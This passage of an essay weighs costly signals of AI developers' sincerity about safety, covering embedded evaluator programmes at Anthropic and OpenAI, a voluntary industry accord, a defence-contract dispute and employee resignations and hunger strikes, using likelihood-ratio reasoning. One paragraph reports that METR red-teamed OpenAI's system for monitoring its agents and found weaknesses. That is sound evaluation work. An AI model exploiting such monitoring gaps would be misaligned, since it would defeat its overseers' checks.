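Anthropic acted first. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October the company gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, office space, company computers and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on removing some kinds of information, such as customer data, but Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks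 the removals were justified.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. The terms differed.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access to systems | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Depends on the project |
| Talking to employees | Employees may share most information, as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before serious conversations with anyone the company hasn't pre-approved |

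Altman had promised "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says that talking to employees helps evaluators find out what they have missed. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such programmes yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the projects, a six-week pilot.

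Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems right. Anthropic has largely carried out its commitment and OpenAI has carried out part of one.

Even Anthropic's arrangement is small. The company compares it to placing government examiners inside large banks but, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they will struggle just to keep up with the company's documents. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas Anthropic chose to let METR in.

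Still, letting evaluators in is a better signal than a pause, because it costs a careless developer more than a careful one. Suppose that evaluators would find and publish a serious problem with probability 0.8 at a careless developer and 0.2 at a careful one, and that the publicity would cost either of them $2 billion. The expected cost is then $1.6 billion for the careless developer and $400 million for the careful one. If being trusted is worth $1 billion, only the careful developer gains by letting evaluators in.

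In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, though it had good reason to expect criticism. OpenAI has also accepted some unwelcome publicity. In October, METR published an account of how one of its employees and a colleague from another organisation spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found new weaknesses in it.

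If a careful developer had a 0.5 probability of giving evaluators the access that Anthropic gave METR, and a careless one had a 0.1 probability, the likelihood ratio would be 5. OpenAI's narrower terms would have a lower ratio, because a careless company could more easily keep evaluators away from its problems under those terms.

### An accord that everyone could sign

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

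The signatures have a diagnostic ratio close to 1, so they are weak evidence of what the companies believe. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that it didn't need to. Refusing to sign would have annoyed the president, and Anthropic and Meta both signed despite their different beliefs, as in Spence's pooling equilibrium.

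A weak promise can also make it easier for a company to drop a stronger one. When OpenAI announced its evaluators, it presented them as supporting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's earlier, much more demanding promise.

### A customer that Anthropic refused

Anthropic's clearest financial sacrifice came from a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million and wanted to use Claude without the company's restrictions. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Information's *AI Agenda* reported in March 2026 that the department had designated the company a "supply chain risk" and cut off commercial ties, and that Anthropic planned to sue.

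The potential loss then grew beyond one department. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a 5 June directive requiring government agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some policy experts saw it as a response to the dispute.

A company that didn't care about its restrictions would probably have agreed to wording that satisfied the department. If such a company would have held out with probability 0.1, and one that did care with probability 0.5, the likelihood ratio is again 5. Anthropic may not have expected such a severe response at first, so the whole loss shouldn't count as a risk it knowingly took. But it went to court after it knew how severe the response was. It could also have hoped to win, or to impress customers and employees who disliked the department's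 demands.

Anthropic's public refusal of the department's terms is good evidence that it meant its restrictions, but weak evidence that it fears a catastrophe, because someone who thought AI would never be dangerous by itself could still object to governments using it to spy on people. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in the same week as the refusal. One difference is that it could keep the restrictions without its competitors' cooperation, whereas it believed that pausing would achieve little unless they paused too.

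### People who gave up their own money or food

Individuals are closer to Henrich's original cases, because a person has one set of beliefs and bears the loss himself. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. At the time, the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

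After journalists reported on the agreements the following month, OpenAI said it wouldn't take anyone's shares, so he kept his. This doesn't weaken the display, because he expected to lose the money when he refused, and someone who thought OpenAI was behaving responsibly would have had little reason to risk it.

Most people who shared Kokotajlo's worries would probably have signed anyway. If a worried employee would refuse with probability 0.3 and an unworried one with probability 0.01, refusing has a likelihood ratio of 30, higher than that of freely eating a mushroom, and signing has a ratio of 0.7/0.99, or about 0.7. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he was sincere, but his colleagues' signatures are only weak evidence that they weren't worried.

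In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. This is fairer to employees, and the public will probably hear more warnings. But each warning will be weaker evidence of sincerity, because former employees can now give it without risking their shares.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, giving up shares he would have received if he had stayed. People who resign because they are bored or have a better offer also lose unvested shares, so the loss is less closely tied to his belief than Kokotajlo's was. His resignation would be better evidence of that belief if he also turned down other well-paid work in AI. Leike, for example, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. His resignation was good evidence that he distrusted OpenAI,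 but not that he thought people should stop building powerful AI.

Employees who stay are also making a choice, and the public hears much less about them. A researcher may stay because he isn't worried, because he wants the money, or because he thinks he can make the company safer from inside. The decision to stay is therefore hard to interpret, but people who count only resignations will overestimate how worried AI researchers are.

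A year before Coxon resigned, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive to say that the company would stop developing more powerful models if its competitors also stopped. He gave up after about a week without getting this statement. Reichstadter's strike lasted about a month.

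A man who didn't think AI was dangerous would gain very little from a month-long hunger strike except attention, which he could get more easily in other ways. The strike is therefore probably even stronger evidence of sincerity than what Kokotajlo did. But hunger strikers needn't know anything special about AI. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for about two years and could judge how the company behaved, so his sincerity is better evidence that something was wrong there.

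### Are the warnings just advertising?

Critics often argue that developers warn of catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. A company that only wanted publicity might well give the same warnings as one that believed them, so the warnings alone aren't good evidence of belief. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release can also be good publicity.

But Altman was saying such things before he had a product to advertise. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He may have changed his mind since.

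Advertising also explains some acts better than others. An advertiser would want the product to seem powerful and the company to seem in control of it. He might welcome a METR finding that Anthropic's AI greatly speeds up the company's research. NPR reports that METR's November review raised concerns about this, but investors may have found it encouraging. An advertiser would be less happy for METR to find that Anthropic hadn't justified its claims about risk, or that OpenAI's monitoring had gaps.

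The more serious criticism is that the developers keep building more powerful AI as fast as they can. If a man said blue mushrooms might poison the whole village but kept planting them, his neighbours would doubt he believed it.

The developers reply that someone else will build the technology anyway, and that a careful company can do more good by working at the frontier than by staying out. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 8% if a careful developer builds the most powerful AI first and 12% if a careless one does. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 12%. If it joins, it has a one in three chance of coming first, but its presence makes its rivals hurry. If hurrying raises the risk from a careless winner to 13%, joining lowers the overall risk to about 11.3%, but if hurrying raises it to 15%, joining increases the overall risk to about 12.7%.

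A developer can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still race if it thinks it is safer than its rivals and doesn't speed them up much. Both beliefs are convenient for it. Several companies have used this argument to justify competing with each other, and they can't all be safer than the rest. Anthropic also acknowledged in its 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, hadn't yet happened.

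A developer that races only because its rivals would overtake it should want a binding rule that slows everyone down, since the rule would remove its reason for racing. Anthropic's policy says that third parties should ideally decide whether each leading developer's safety case is good enough. General support for regulation is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company can praise the idea and still oppose every bill. Better evidence would be which bills a company lobbied for when it expected them to pass, and whether it supported any that would have delayed its own next model.
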